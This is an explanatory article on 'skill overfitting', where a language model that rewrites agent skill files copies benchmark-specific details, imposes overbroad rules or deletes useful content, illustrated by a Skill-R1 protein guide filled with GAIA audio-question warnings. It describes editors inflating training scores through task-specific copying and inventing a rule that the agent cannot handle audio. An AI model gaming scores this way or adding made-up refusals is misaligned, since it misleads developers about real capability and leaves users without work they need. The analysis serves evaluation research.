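# How a language model that edits agent instructions can overfit to benchmark questions

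## What is a skill file, and how does a language model come to edit it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as running a command or a search, and uses each result to choose the next step. The text it reads before it starts partly determines how well it does. A skill file is one such text. It contains reusable instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets or filling in PDF forms. People can write these files by hand. Several research groups have also built systems in which a second language model rewrites the file based on the agent's results on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method.

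The rewriting often raises the score on those tasks. Some of the rise may come from task details that the model wrote into the file, and these details are useless or even harmful on new tasks of the same kind. Researchers call this skill overfitting, after the problem in statistics where a curve that follows every data point predicts new points badly.

### What the file holds and how an agent loads it

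A skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format. SKILL.md opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which covers what the skill does and when to use it. The rest is free text, and the specification recommends including step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. "Skill file" in the wide sense includes these, since an editing model can rewrite them too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and opened it as a standard in December 2025. Many agents now share it, and *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among them.

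Here is an invented example, without the format's punctuation, for joining plain-text tables (CSV files):

```
name: combine-tables
description: Join several CSV files into one table. Use when a task supplies more than one.
1. Run: head -n 3 *.csv   and compare the column names.
2. Run: python scripts/join.py --key <shared column> --out <file the task asks for>
3. Read codes such as 00412 as text; as numbers they lose their leading zeros.
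```

Steps 1 and 2 are executable guidance, meaning commands, code and steps that an agent can carry out. Step 3 is a warning, presumably written after somebody made the mistake. The angle brackets mark the column and the output file as blanks for the agent to fill in from its task.

Real files are longer. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) includes a complete sample skill file for Codex that sets up a small web application. The file contains a line on when to use the skill, the folder structure to produce, the installation commands in order, and a "definition of done" that an outsider could check, such as whether the development server starts and two particular files exist.

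At startup, an agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a description matches the task, the agent reads the whole body of SKILL.md, for which the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, Claude reads the main file with a shell command, sees that the task involves a form, and opens a second file on forms before starting the task. A script in the same folder extracts the form fields, and Claude can run it without reading its code.

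The model loads the rest of the file only if the description leads it to, so even excellent instructions have no effect if the description is vague.

### The parts of the editing loop

Some editing by language models happens in everyday use. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as they work together. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that compares a skill's description with sample prompts and suggests changes. The company ran it on six of its public skills and found that five triggered more reliably. The research systems go further and run the whole cycle of trial and revision without a person.

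*Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a task model, an editor and a verifier. The task model is the language model that reads the skill file and does the task. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The editor is the language model that rewrites the file. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and result, and the verifier is the program or rubric that scores it. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls the task model the target model and the editor the optimizer model, while Huang and colleagues call them the solver and the evolver. One model can fill both roles, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments.

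Around the task model sits the harness: the prompts, tools, memory, skill files and control logic, in short everything about the agent except the weights. Yang and colleagues write a single run as

$$(\tau, r) = h(M, x, s)$$

where the harness $h$ takes the model $M$, the task $x$ and the skill file $s$, and returns a rollout $\tau$ and a score $r$ between 0 and 1. The skill file has its own place in the formula because it is the only part that changes from round to round.

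Each round starts with the task model attempting a batch of benchmark tasks with the current file, which is often empty in the first round. The verifier then scores each rollout. For Kundel and Chua's web application, a short program checks whether the agent ran the installation command and whether the expected file exists, and a second model call grades style against a rubric. Huang and colleagues' verifier for spreadsheet tasks recalculates every formula in the agent's workbook, compares the cells with those of a reference workbook, and passes the rollout only if they all match.

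Next the editor reads the rollouts and their scores and writes a candidate, a proposed new version of the file. What else it reads varies. In one setting, Huang and colleagues let the editor open the expected workbooks of the tasks it was learning from; in another, it learned only whether each attempt had passed. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) let the part of their editor that diagnoses failures see the correct answers, and state that those answers do not pass into the skills. An editor with the answers can find out why an attempt failed, but it also has more material that it could copy into the file.

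Last comes the acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether the candidate replaces the current file. Then the next round begins.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, put the loop into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the skill file at round $t$ and $F_t$ the feedback from running the agent with that file on training tasks, such as the rollouts that failed. The editor $E$ writes a candidate

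$$s_t' = E(s_t, F_t)$$

and the gate settles what the next round starts from:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_t' & \text{when the gate accepts the new version} \\ s_t & \text{when the gate rejects it} \end{cases}$$

After $T$ rounds, the method outputs one final file, $\hat{s}$, which is either the last version or the one with the best validation score. The agent then loads $\hat{s}$ for every new task, with no further edits. Everything the editor learns comes through $F_t$, which draws on a few dozen tasks in most of these experiments. The gate is the only step in the loop where other tasks can affect the file.

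Four methods come up again and again in this literature, and they differ mostly in what they edit and in their gate:

- SkillOpt, from Yang and colleagues, makes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements in a single document, and keeps the result only if it scores strictly higher on validation tasks.
- EvoSkill, from Alzubi and colleagues, creates or revises skill folders after failures and keeps a fixed number of the versions that score highest on validation tasks.
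- Trace2Skill, which Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Trace2Skill*, drafts separate patches to a skill folder from many rollouts and merges them, keeping lessons that recur and dropping one-off ones, with no score for the merged file to beat.
- GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, rewrites prompts, adds a new version to its pool if it beats its parent on a small batch of training tasks, and finally picks the version with the best average on a validation set.

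The newer EvoSkill v2 has no gate and accepts every version. Huang and colleagues argue that a gate can reject a good edit when its scores come from a few noisy attempts. They rely on the editor to undo bad edits later.

### Training, validation and test tasks

The loop needs three separate sets of tasks. The editor learns from the training tasks. The validation tasks are used to decide which edits to accept or which version to keep. The test tasks are withheld until the file is final, when the agent attempts them.

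The same division works at a very small scale. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, a guide to improving only the description line, suggests using about 20 sample requests, some of which should trigger the skill and some of which should not. About 60% of them guide the revisions, and the other 40% are used only to compare versions. The guide warns that the best version may not be the last. For a more rigorous check, it recommends writing five to ten new requests at the end as a test set. It describes adding specific keywords from failed requests as the typical mistake.

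The invented skill above shows why a training score can overstate the quality of a skill file. Suppose every training task the agent failed had tables that shared a column called `customer_id` and asked for an output file called `summary.csv`. An editor could replace the angle-bracket placeholders in step 2 with those two names. The agent would then pass all of these tasks, a gate that used only those tasks would accept the edit, and the training score would rise as it would after a real improvement. But a user whose tables share a column called `order_no` would get an error or a wrong table.

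Measured cases have the same shape. Piao and colleagues ran SkillOpt on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet edits, with 40 training and 40 test tasks:

| | Training tasks passed | Test tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no skill file | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Agent with SkillOpt's final file | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Gain | 25.0 points | 12.5 points |

A developer who watched only the training tasks would report a gain of 25 points, but a user would get about half of that. The top row shows that the test tasks were harder to begin with, so the drop from 67.5% on the training tasks to 40.0% on the test tasks exaggerates the problem. Comparing the two gains is fairer. Each set has 40 tasks, so one task counts for 2.5 points and the user's gain is five more tasks solved.

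Huang and colleagues counted how many spreadsheet tasks their agent passed on all three attempts. On 57 training tasks, the number rose from 10 with no skill to 36 after the editor's second turn. On 57 validation tasks, which the editor never saw, it rose from 5 to 10. An overfitted skill file can still be well worth having, though its training score is a bad guide to how much it helps. On the test tasks, the agent passed 126 of 312 attempts with the finished skills and 81 without them.

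The gap can also appear when nothing in the file's text is wrong. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports results on GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions that call for documents, spreadsheets and web pages. The system could retry each training question up to three times and improve its skills between attempts, and its success rate on those questions rose from 65.1% to 91.6%. On unseen test questions it reached 66.0%. The retries explain part of that difference, but a case study also found that most of the skills from training never triggered during testing, because no test question was similar enough. Some of the benefit still carried over to the test questions, since a version without skill optimisation scored only 52.3%.

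Validation scores are a better guide, though a gate that reuses the same tasks every round will sometimes choose a version that scored well by luck. Only the test tasks can stand in for the user's own tasks, and only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information about them reaches the editor or the file. Huang and colleagues enforce this physically by keeping the validation and test attempts, and their scores, off the machine that runs their editor.

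### What editing a file does not change

The usual way to adapt a language model to a kind of task is to change its weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, an algorithm uses the verifier's scores as rewards and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can take tens of thousands of rollouts and requires access to the weights, which the makers of many leading models do not provide. Agrawal and colleagues compared one such algorithm with GEPA, which rewrites prompts instead, on six tasks. GEPA did 6% better on average, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

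A skill file is text, so a person can read it, delete a line, or give the file to another agent. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a blog post on Yang and colleagues' method, reports that a spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the score from 22.1 to 81.8 when the researchers moved it unchanged into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody can extract a lesson from a model's weights and move it that way. In Skill-R1, Vishe and colleagues combine text editing with weight training, using reinforcement learning to train the editor, a small model, to write better skill files. The task model's weights stay fixed, and it still receives the skill as text.

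Skill overfitting is easy to confuse with a better-known problem, the presence of benchmark questions and answers in a model's pretraining data, the text it first learned from. A model trained on such data may recall an answer instead of working it out. Because the answer is stored in the model's weights, it can raise the score with or without a skill file, and editing the file can't remove it. An overfitted skill file can arise even when the task model has had no earlier exposure to the benchmark, and deleting the file ends its effect. The two problems can mix in principle, since an editor that memorized a benchmark during its own pretraining could write an answer into the file without having seen that task in the loop.

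## What did one overfitted skill file look like?

In the appendix to Skill-R1, Vishe and colleagues show how two editors revised the same skill file, a guide to working with protein structures. Both editors were Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion weights, but only one had gone through Skill-R1's reinforcement learning. The untrained editor deleted all the code and filled most of the file with warnings about a calculus student's audio recording.

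### Three versions of the protein file

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Each structure has a short ID, such as 5wb7, and a text file that lists its atoms and their coordinates line by line. The original skill file, named `pdb`, is a guide to these files for an agent that can write Python. Its description covers reading, analysing and converting the files, and computing distances between atoms.

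The body opens with a short program that uses Biopython, a free library for biology. The program reads a PDB file with the parser that Biopython's *Going 3D* recommends, turns the file into a hierarchy of models, chains, residues and atoms, and prints the number of residues in each chain. A table of line types then distinguishes the protein's own atoms (ATOM lines) from those of water and other attached molecules (HETATM lines). Further sections cover distances, attached molecules, sequences and reading the atom lines by hand.

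After three rounds of edits by the trained editor, the file still has a program that parses a structure. The program now prints a message if the PDB file is missing, is meant to do the same if Biopython is missing, and stops with an error if the structure contains no models, chains or residues. A note at the end rules out audio recordings. The untrained editor replaced the whole body with seven bullet points and an example of incorrect use.

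| | Original | Trained editor's version | Untrained editor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Covers PDB files | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Parsing program | Yes, for `structure.pdb` | Yes, for `5wb7.pdb` | None |
| Table of line types | Yes | Not in the printed listing | None |
| Protein 5wb7 | Absent | File name in the code | Example of a correct ID |
| Benchmark task identifier | Absent | Absent | Example of an incorrect ID |
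| Audio recordings | Absent | One note | Five of the seven bullet points, and the only example |

Of the seven bullet points, only the instruction to check that the ID is valid and in the archive would help with proteins in general. Another contrasts the ID 5wb7 with a 36-character string that no user would type. The other five are about audio files, lectures and page numbers.

Since the description stayed the same, an agent would still open this file for every protein task and find almost nothing useful. The audio warnings are also in the wrong place, because an agent reads them only after opening the skill. The description could keep an agent from opening the wrong skill, and it already mentioned only proteins and molecules.

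### Where the copied details came from

The details come from GAIA, the benchmark of varied questions on which Vishe and colleagues ran their agent. The protein ID, 5wb7, comes from a question that asks for the distance between the first two atoms in the protein's file, computed with Biopython. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) includes this question as a sample from its agent's logs.

Agent KB is a store of lessons from earlier attempts, and Tang and colleagues use this question to show what it adds. Without it, their agent often picked lines that described water and so measured the wrong pair of atoms. A table of line types addresses that mistake, but the untrained editor deleted its table. Agent KB's lesson from the question was to use only the ATOM lines and to give the answer to three decimal places. The advice about ATOM lines could help with many proteins, but the three decimal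 places come from the wording of this question.

The audio recording comes from a question about a calculus exam, not biology. In the recording, a professor announces the recommended reading for the exam, and the agent has to list the page numbers in ascending order. GAIA puts the question in Level 1, the easiest of its three levels. *AgentOrchestra* (2025), which presents a system of cooperating agents, includes the question among its case studies. Its agent transcribed the recording and extracted the page numbers.

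For the same question, the untrained editor wrote a fixed reply saying that the agent cannot extract page numbers from audio. An agent that followed this instruction would fail the question the text came from. Copied content therefore doesn't always raise the training score. Some of it only records a failure and may not help on any task.

Vishe and colleagues identify the 36-character string as a GAIA task identifier but don't say which task it belongs to. The way GAIA stores its attachments suggests an answer. According to the benchmark's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, some questions come with an extra file, and a field in the question's record identifies it. The user Wituz posted one record there, in *Where to find the right files?*, in which the attached spreadsheet's name is the task identifier followed by `.xlsx`. If the protein question has an attachment named this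 way, the string in the skill file was the name of the structure file the agent was supposed to open, and the untrained editor listed the right file as an example of a wrong ID.

We also have to infer how two unrelated questions ended up in one skill file. Each Skill-R1 run keeps its own copy of the skill folder, so a file that the editor rewrote for one question can still be there when the agent works on another. Probably the agent opened the protein skill while it worked on the audio question, and the editor recorded that the skill had not helped.

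### How Skill-R1 trains its editor

Skill-R1 works on one question at a time, in rounds that Vishe and colleagues call generations. In each generation, the editor reads the question, the earlier rollouts and their scores, then writes a new skill file. The task model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the file to attempt the question $K$ times. The verifier scores each rollout 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Skill-R1 has no acceptance gate, so it carries a new file into the next generation even when that file did worse than the one before.

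Skill-R1 also uses the scores to train the editor, with an extension of a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In ordinary GRPO, the model being trained writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Skill-R1 computes two advantages. The within-generation advantage compares a rollout with the others that used the same skill file. If $r_g^{(i)}$ is the score of rollout $i$ in generation $g$, and $\bar r_g$ is the average score of that generation's $K$ rollouts, then

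$$A_{\text{within}} = r_g^{(i)} - \bar r_g$$

The between-generation advantage compares the average with that of the previous generation:

$$A_{\text{between}}(g) = \bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1}, \qquad A_{\text{between}}(1) = 0$$

The total for each rollout is $A_{\text{within}} + \lambda A_{\text{between}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of progress between generations. Two further terms, standard in GRPO, limit how much the editor changes in one step.

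This invented example uses four rollouts per generation and $\lambda = 0.5$. The original file passes two rollouts. The editor's first rewrite passes one, and its second passes three.

| | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts passed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Within-generation advantage of a passed rollout | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Within-generation advantage of a failed rollout | −0.25 | −0.75 |
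| $\lambda$ × between-generation advantage | 0 | +0.25 |
| Total advantage of a passed rollout | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Total advantage of a failed rollout | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Sum over the four rollouts | 0 | +1.00 |

The bottom row matters most because the editor wrote only one text per generation. All four rollouts used that text, so the sum of their advantages determines whether the algorithm makes it more or less likely. The within-generation advantages are differences from an average, so in the formulas as printed they cancel out, apart from a small effect of the terms that limit each step. Almost everything the editor learns about the quality of its files therefore comes from the between-generation advantage.

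That advantage is defined as zero for the first rewrite. In the example, the editor received no penalty when it replaced the original file and the pass rate fell from two in four to one in four. It then received credit for the recovery. An editor is also most likely to discard good original material in the first rewrite. Vishe and colleagues' formulas contain no direct comparison between an edited file and the original, though their code may differ from the formulas.

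Every score in these formulas comes from the question the editor has just read, and Vishe and colleagues state their goal as better performance on that question. A skill file containing the answer would therefore get the highest possible score. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trains an editor, instead defines its ideal objective by the agent's behaviour on held-out tasks.

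The name `5wb7.pdb` in the code is consistent with Skill-R1's goal, since a file that serves one question can name that question's protein. It becomes a mistake when an agent loads the file for a different protein. Vishe and colleagues define a skill as a reusable procedure and say their trained editor captures "transferable structure", but their training signal doesn't measure whether a skill can be reused or its structure transfers.

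### The scores, and which differences exceed chance

Vishe and colleagues compared four set-ups on GAIA and on WebWalker, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by following links through several web pages. GPT-4o-mini did the tasks in all four. One set-up used ordinary GRPO to train the same editor without the repeated generations.

| | GAIA (165 tasks) | WebWalker (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
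| No skill file | 10 (6.1%) | 2 (2%) |
| Editor trained with ordinary GRPO | 49 (29.7%) | 22 (22%) |
| Skill-R1 with the untrained editor | 51 (30.9%) | 19 (19%) |
| Skill-R1 with the trained editor | 69 (41.8%) | 26 (26%) |

With so few tasks, some of these differences could be luck. A rough check treats the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If two set-ups pass fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

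$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the trained and untrained editors on GAIA this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.418 \times 0.582 + 0.309 \times 0.691}{165}} \approx 0.053$$

or 5.3 percentage points. The actual difference is 10.9 points, about 2.1 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

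| | GAIA difference | In standard errors | WebWalker difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO minus no skill file | +23.6 points | 5.9 | +20 points | 4.6 |
| Untrained editor minus ordinary GRPO | +1.2 points | 0.2 | −3 points | 0.5 |
| Trained editor minus ordinary GRPO | +12.1 points | 2.3 | +4 points | 0.7 |
| Trained editor minus untrained editor | +10.9 points | 2.1 | +7 points | 1.2 |

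All three editing set-ups clearly beat the agent with no skill file. The untrained editor and ordinary GRPO are indistinguishable on both benchmarks. Their order reverses on WebWalker by only three tasks, which could easily be chance, so the reversal is weak evidence for Vishe and colleagues' claim that the untrained editor overfits. The trained editor's lead over the untrained one is probably real on GAIA and uncertain on WebWalker. Across both benchmarks, the trained editor solved 95 of 265 tasks and the untrained one solved 70, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors.

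The results for smaller groups of questions are even weaker evidence. Vishe and colleagues emphasise the gains on GAIA's hardest level, where the trained editor solved ten of 26 tasks (38.5%) and the untrained editor solved eight. Nine of the 18 extra tasks that the trained editor solved on GAIA were in the easiest level. Each of the three editing set-ups solved eight of the 37 WebWalker questions that need only a single source.

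The calculation is rough and could err in either direction. All the set-ups faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would usually be more precise, but the tables don't contain the results needed for one. On the other hand, each row may depend on a single training run, and another run could produce a better or worse editor. Even the same agent would not get exactly the same score on the same questions again. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that GAIA results vary from run to run because agents fetch live web pages and chain many steps together.

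Extra attempts may also help explain the large gap to the agent with no skill file. Vishe and colleagues plot progress over five generations, counting a task as solved if at least one rollout got it right. An agent that solves a question one time in ten has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four tries, even if its instructions don't improve. The paper does not state whether the main tables count tasks this way, or how many attempts the agent with no skill file had. The comparison between the trained and untrained editors is fairer because both ran the same loop.

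The plot suggests that the loop also improves the agent's answers. The average score per rollout, which extra attempts cannot raise, went from 0.06 in the first generation to 0.44 in the fifth, with the largest jump by the third. The first figure is close to the 6.1% scored by the agent with no skill file. But the editor kept seeing the same questions, together with the verifier's judgement of every earlier answer, so part of the improvement could come from ruling out wrong answers to those questions.

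None of the scores comes from a separate test set. Skill-R1 learned from and reported on all 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set, a count that Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* confirms. Other projects report on the same questions but train on different data. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for instance, trained its coordinating model on 2,339 tasks from another collection. In the terms of the previous section, 41.8% is a training score, and these tables don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks.

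### Does the case show that training stops the copying?

Vishe and colleagues use the two edited files to explain the scores. They say the trained editor uses rollouts as evidence for focused repairs, while the untrained editor overfits to incidental details. The listings support part of this explanation, since only the trained editor kept a program that an agent can run.

The trained editor copied too, though training seems to have reduced the copying in this file. Its program opens `5wb7.pdb`, where the original used the neutral name `structure.pdb`. An agent that ran the code unchanged for another protein would get an error, or an answer about the wrong protein if a copy of 5wb7 was in the folder. The program also examines only the first chain, while the original went through all of them. The first chain is probably enough for a question about the first two atoms in a file, but an agent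 that used this code for a protein with several chains would miss the rest. The trained editor's note about `.mp3` files very likely comes from the same calculus question.

One of the added safeguards doesn't work. The program is meant to print installation advice if Biopython is missing, but the line that loads Biopython comes before the block that catches the error, so Python would stop before reaching the advice. The editor also added a line that loads NumPy, a library for numerical work, which the printed code never uses. The check for a missing PDB file works, though Python already reports missing files.

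It is also unclear how much of the original the trained editor kept. Vishe and colleagues say it preserved the entire reference, but their printout of its version has no table of line types and no sections on distances or sequences. They mark the passages they left out to save space in the printout of the original, but the printout of the trained editor's version has no such mark. Elsewhere in the paper, they say editing usually follows a "prune then specialize" pattern, in which broad reference documents quickly shrink to short routines. If that happened here, the trained editor also discarded most of the guide and differed from the untrained one mainly in keeping the opening program.

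Vishe and colleagues report no test of any of the three files on other proteins. They call the untrained editor's version useless for any unseen PDB task. That is nearly right as a description of the text, but the file might still do an agent little harm, because GPT-4o-mini may be able to write the Biopython code from memory. It might equally have needed the guide. The benchmark scores can't settle this, because one GAIA task is worth 0.6 percentage points and a skill for protein files can't directly affect more than a few of the 165 tasks. The 18-task gap between the editors must come mostly from other skill files, which the paper does not print.

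The case therefore documents copying in detail, but it does not measure skill overfitting. A comparison with unseen tasks was feasible. GAIA has a second set of questions with private answers. Tang and colleagues count 680 tasks in the full WebWalker benchmark, and Skill-R1 used 100 of them. For the protein file alone, a dozen other structures and a few simple questions about each would have been enough for a first test of all three versions.

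Both models were also weak for 2026. The trained editor brought GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to 41.8% on GAIA. Without stored lessons, Tang and colleagues' agent reached 55.2% on the same questions with GPT-4.1 and 58.8% with Claude 3.7, both from early 2025. *AgentOrchestra* reports 89% on the questions with private answers. An editor with 4 billion weights may confuse a protein ID with a file name where a larger model would not. But a larger model could still write a correct, fluent guide to protein 5wb7, and a reader would find that harder to recognize as overfitting than a paragraph about calculus homework.

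## Why does an editor write benchmark details into general instructions?

The untrained editor's protein file had three faults. It contained details copied from two benchmark questions, it included a blanket rule, based on one failed attempt, that the agent cannot handle audio, and it had lost its code. Each of these faults can occur without the others.

*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prompts deteriorate when a language model keeps rewriting them, gives an example of copying on its own. In a prompt for counting objects, one broad rule is to list every item before giving a total, and a narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables whenever the input mentions them. The tomato rule presumably comes from a single question, but it applies only to inputs with tomatoes and deletes nothing, so on other questions it just takes up space.

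An editor can overgeneralise without copying any benchmark details. For example, a rule that every task must produce a summary file mentions no benchmark item, but it is wrong for any task that requires something else. Shrinking a long file to two vague sentences is a different error, because it loses code without copying anything or imposing a wrong rule.

Six features of the editing loop help produce these faults. Controlled experiments support two of them: rewriting the whole file at once, and editing without a record of earlier edits. The evidence for the other four comes mostly from reading skill files, prompts and algorithms.

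### One failure fits many rules

Suppose a question about a scanned document has the answer "10 mg", and the agent answers "10". An editor could conclude that this document's answer needs "mg", that doses need units, that all quantities need units, or that the agent should copy whatever follows a number. Each of these rules would fix the answer, so the editor can't tell which is right by running the task again. Seeing more failures would help, but the editor usually sees only a few at a time.

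Piao and colleagues trace the problem to the update step, $s_t' = E(s_t, F_t)$, which does not separate procedures that apply to other tasks from details of the tasks that failed. The editor has to judge from general knowledge how widely each lesson applies. Skill-R1 is an extreme case because its editor reads the history of a single question.

Experiments have only partly tested this argument. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) had an editor write rules by comparing a weak model's failure with a stronger model's attempt at the same task. When the editor worked from one such pair at a time, it ended with 85 rules across five benchmarks, and the weak model averaged 59.0% on test tasks. When the editor saw four rollouts per update, it ended with only 46 rules, but the weak model's average was about the same, at 59.4%.

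Learning from one task at a time can still improve performance on new tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that updates an agent's notes after each training task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average test score from 42.4% to 59.4% with up to five passes through the training tasks. A single pass reached 56.8%, so repetition helped on new tasks even though it gave the editor more chances to copy details from the training tasks.

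Giving the editor correct answers helped too, although it gave the editor more to copy. On FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE raised test accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% with the correct answers to the training questions, but only to 71.1% without them.

### A fix for some tasks becomes a rule for all

Piao and colleagues observed this change in a SkillOpt run on RBioBench, their own benchmark, in which an agent writes and runs R programs for clinical and biological data. In round 2, the editor added general checks, such as verifying that all required files exist and counting a table's rows and columns. In round 9, it changed an instruction from creating summary files when required to creating one for every task. The table compares each edit with the version before it.

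| | Round 2: general checks | Round 9: compulsory summary file |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | +2.5 points (net gain of 1 task in 40) | +5.0 points (net gain of 2) |
| Test tasks | +10.0 points (net gain of 4 tasks in 40) | −5.0 points (net loss of 2) |

A developer who saw only the training scores would prefer the round 9 edit. The scores come from running the agent with each version, but the explanation for them is based on reading the changed lines. Chance could account for part of such small differences. Piao and colleagues offer the pair as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

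A rule can apply to every task without being harmful. The round 2 checks also apply to every task and name a file, `summary.csv`, but checking that the required files exist is right whatever the task requires. The old instruction about summaries was also right for every task because it included the words "when required", which the round 9 edit removed.

With SkillOpt's final skill file for RBioBench, the agent passed 15% of the training tasks, compared with 42.5% without a skill file. The run as a whole was not a case of skill overfitting, because the file hurt performance even on the training tasks.

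Telling an editor to avoid details may lead it to overgeneralise. Shi and colleagues instruct their editor to write conditions that do not depend on file names, cell addresses or particular objects. One of the resulting rules, for reading numbers in scanned documents, is to remove leading punctuation such as a hyphen or dash. The rule probably came from a document in which the dash was only part of the layout. It contains no benchmark detail, but it also lacks a condition limiting it to such cases, so it would turn −250 into 250 in a table of profits and losses.

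### The failure concerns another file

When an agent has many skill files, the editor may revise one that had nothing to do with the failure, which probably explains why the protein guide accumulated warnings about audio. Vishe and colleagues' published algorithm has no step for moving the lesson to another file or leaving the selected file alone, so the editor has to write something, and an irrelevant failure may be its only new material. This error is more likely on GAIA because, according to *Memento-Skills*, its questions have little in common.

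GEPA can similarly put a lesson in the wrong prompt. It improves systems made of several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and one for summarising the results. It picks prompts to revise in rotation, and a language model then explains the system's successes and failures by what the chosen prompt contains or omits. A failure that began in the summaries can therefore lead to a new instruction about queries. Agrawal and colleagues limit the damage by supplying feedback on each prompt separately where they can, and by requiring a new version to beat the one it was revised from on a small batch of tasks.

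The editor has more options in *SkillEvolBench* (2026), a benchmark for turning experience into skills. The editing prompt suggests one skill to revise, but the editor may instead revise a different one, add a new one or return every file unchanged. In Shi and colleagues' work, the editor doesn't have to choose between skills, because each benchmark has a single skill file and the agent always reads all of it.

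The evidence for this cause, one documented file and the design of the loops, shows how a lesson can end up in the wrong place but not how often that happens.

### Rewriting the whole file deletes whatever the editor leaves out

An editor can return either a list of changes, which keeps every paragraph the editor doesn't delete or replace, or a complete new text, which loses anything the editor doesn't reproduce. The longer the file, the more the editor has to reproduce when it returns a complete new text.

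Zhang and colleagues call the result context collapse. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model keeps notes on past tasks and rewrites them in full as it goes. After 60 steps on AppWorld, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7%. One step later, the notes were 122 tokens long and the score was 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. This is a single case, and it doesn't show why a short summary would do harm.

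Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a controlled comparison. They ran ACE on AppWorld with and without its usual incremental updates, in which the editor writes only new or changed entries and ordinary code merges them into the notes.

| | Tasks completed | Groups of related tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE without incremental updates | 67.3% | 46.4% |
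| ACE with incremental updates | 76.2% | 64.3% |

Without incremental updates, ACE kept less than a third of its gain in completed tasks. The model, the tasks and the rest of the method stayed the same, so the change in how the notes were updated very likely caused the difference. The comparison measures how much losing content reduces task completion, but it does not show whether the rewritten notes contained copied details.

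Instructions can also lose useful detail gradually. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such a prompt contains no benchmark detail, but it only describes what a competent model would do anyway.

Zhang and colleagues accept that brief instructions are enough for some tasks, such as a number puzzle that one reusable rule can solve. Collapse matters when the agent depends on details it cannot easily work out again, such as the input format a particular app requires.

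### The editor's own prompt can ask for task facts

GEPA's editor works from a standard prompt, which Agrawal and colleagues print in an appendix. The editor receives the current instruction and examples of the agent's inputs, its responses and the feedback on them. Agrawal and colleagues ask it to find all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and put it in the new instruction, because the agent may not have that information later. They then ask the editor to include any strategy the agent used that generalizes.

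DSPy's *GEPA Advanced* gives a default prompt with the same wording. DSPy is a software library for building programs from language-model calls, and anyone who runs GEPA through it uses this prompt unless they replace it.

The request makes sense for facts that many tasks share, such as a tool's unusual date format. But "the task" could mean either the kind of task or the particular example the editor is given, and the second reading encourages the editor to copy details from that example.

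Copying a benchmark detail into a prompt can be harmless, as in one of GEPA's finished prompts. The prompt is for writing a follow-up search when a question needs facts from several documents. Most of it is general advice, such as to look for the missing piece instead of paraphrasing the question. It also includes the search "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which almost certainly comes from a training question. But the prompt labels this search as an example, and it illustrates a general rule, to search for the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish. An agent with a question about another island could still follow that rule.

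It is uncertain whether GEPA's wording increases harmful copying. A direct test would compare several runs with this request to several without it, with everything else the same.

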